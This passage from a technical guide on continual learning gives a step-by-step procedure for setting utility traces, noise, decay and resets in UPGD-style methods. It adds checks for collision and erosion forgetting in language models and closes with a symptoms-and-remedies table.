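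The right amount of renewal depends on how much old knowledge still matters. Resetting every weight in Han and colleagues' small language model did worse than continuing without a reset, because the lost knowledge was worth more than the regained plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) notes that periodically resetting a whole reinforcement-learning network causes sharp drops in performance, even when the agent can relearn from stored experience.

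In reinforcement learning, *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) moves every unit part of the way towards fresh starting values, by an amount that depends on the unit's utility. A temporarily idle unit would therefore lose only some of its knowledge. But the algorithm sets every unit's running utility back to 1 after each reset, which discards the record of earlier usefulness. A unit that stays idle for several reset intervals would probably lose a little more each time.

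### A procedure for choosing settings

The steps below start with diagnosis because protection and renewal can each make the other failure worse.

1. **Find out which failure is present.** Train a new network on the current task with the same data and settings. If it learns better than the old network, the old one has lost plasticity. To measure forgetting, retest the network on held-out data from an earlier task. If storage is impossible but tasks return, compare accuracy over the first few hundred samples of a task's second appearance with its first. No improvement suggests that the network has kept little.

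2. **Choose the mechanism.** For forgetting alone, a penalty with a fixed anchor is a good choice if the learner knows when tasks end. Without boundaries, a gate is simpler. For lost plasticity alone, try weight decay with noise before adding utility scores, since it held up well in many tests. If it fails, try resets, and prefer weight resets in small networks and those with layer normalization. If both failures are present, use UPGD-W or combine a reset method with separate protection.

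3. **Set the trace from the return time.** To keep half of a settled trace over $R$ steps, set $\beta_u$ to about $1 - 0.69/R$. This gives 0.993 for 100 steps, 0.9997 for 2,500 and 0.999986 for 50,000. If old tasks never return, start with 0.9 and try longer traces only if the gates fluctuate too much. If a task is away for much longer than it lasts, use stored examples or a fixed anchor.

4. **Set the noise.** Over $R$ steps without gradients, noise moves a weight with no utility by about $0.5\alpha\sigma\sqrt{R}$. Keep this well below the size of a typical useful weight. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the movement is 0.025 after 2,500 steps and 0.25 after 250,000.

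5. **Set the decay last.** Over the same period, decay leaves a share of about $e^{-\alpha\lambda R}$ of an idle weight. UPGD-W applies decay outside the gate, so a longer trace doesn't help. To keep 90% over 2,500 steps with $\alpha = 0.01$, $\lambda$ has to be about 0.004 or less.

Reviving dead units takes enough noise and decay to change their weights substantially, which can conflict with steps 4 and 5. Because of the limits of its gate, UPGD can't revive dead weights without perturbing idle ones at least half as strongly. If tasks return only after dead units would have had time to revive, no noise level both revives dead units and protects idle weights well. Rare resets, with utility scored on old examples, are then a better choice.

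The stream used for tuning should contain returning tasks if the real one does. Otherwise, a search based on online accuracy will favour short traces for the reasons above. Elsayed and Mahmood consider the need for tuning a weakness of UPGD in lifelong learning, since a learner that never stops can't be tested in advance on everything it will encounter. They suggest that the learner search for good settings as it runs. Gradual change may also require different settings.

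### Extra checks for language models

The right remedy for forgetting in a language model depends on whether it comes from a few large conflicts or many small ones. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* calls the first kind *collision* and the second *erosion*. A collision occurs when the training text demands a token that the model considers very unlikely while it confidently expects another. The paper measures this conflict as

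$$E = 1 - 2p + \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the required token and the sum covers all tokens. If the model gives 5% to the required token and 90% to one other, $E$ is about 1.7. Skipping tokens with $E$ above 1.5 or 1.8 reduced collisions and changed accuracy on the new mathematics task by at most 2.6 points. A cutoff of 1.0 removed many ordinary tokens and sharply reduced learning.

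Erosion produces no such extreme values. In one example, training on worked solutions gradually made a model less likely to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Skipping extreme tokens barely helped, but using a different response format for the new training data preserved most of the old behaviour. Standard accuracy can hide this kind of forgetting, so the paper tracks the total probability the model gives to the answer letters.

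To study lost plasticity, the paper measures how much of a future task's learning signal passes back through the *readout*, the final matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores. During training on about 100 million tokens of medical text, this share fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, and the model became slower to learn them. Restoring the original readout recovered part of the lost ability, with larger gains where the share had fallen further (rank correlation 0.83). If the share falls, it is therefore reasonable to consider renewing the readout first, though restoring its old values may also remove what it has learned since.

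### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A returning task is as hard as the first time | Loss of idle weights | Compare the trace's half-life and the number of resets with the return time | Lengthen the trace, reset less often or score utility on old examples |
| Errors persist after each switch | Protection of outdated weights | Hold all gates at 0.5 for a few hundred samples after a switch | Shorten the trace or leave the last layer ungated |
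| A new network learns the current task better | Lost plasticity | Count dead units; measure weights and gradients | Add decay and noise, or resets |
| Almost all gates are close to 0.5 | One very high utility | Plot the ratios $\hat U/\eta$ | Use local scaling or a steeper sigmoid |
| Useful weights keep shrinking | Decay outside the gate | Run briefly with $\lambda = 0$ | Lower $\lambda$ or move decay inside the gate |
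| The loss jumps after resets | Resets of active units, or layer normalization | Record the loss just before and after each reset | Lower the reset rate or reset single weights |
| Stronger protection under Adam increases forgetting | A gate placed before Adam's normalization | Compare step sizes with and without the gate | Apply the gate to Adam's finished step |

A task switch can be hard to detect from the inputs alone. Cottart and colleagues point out that a network may remain confident when familiar inputs are given new labels, so uncertainty computed without labels can miss the change. When labels are available, a sudden rise in the loss is a more reliable signal.

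The first two symptoms can occur together, for example when tasks return with different labels. They require opposite changes to the trace, so a single decay rate can't fix both. One option is to use a short trace for the output layer, where the label assignments change, and a long one for the layers below. Elsayed and Mahmood used the same rate throughout the network, so they didn't test this.
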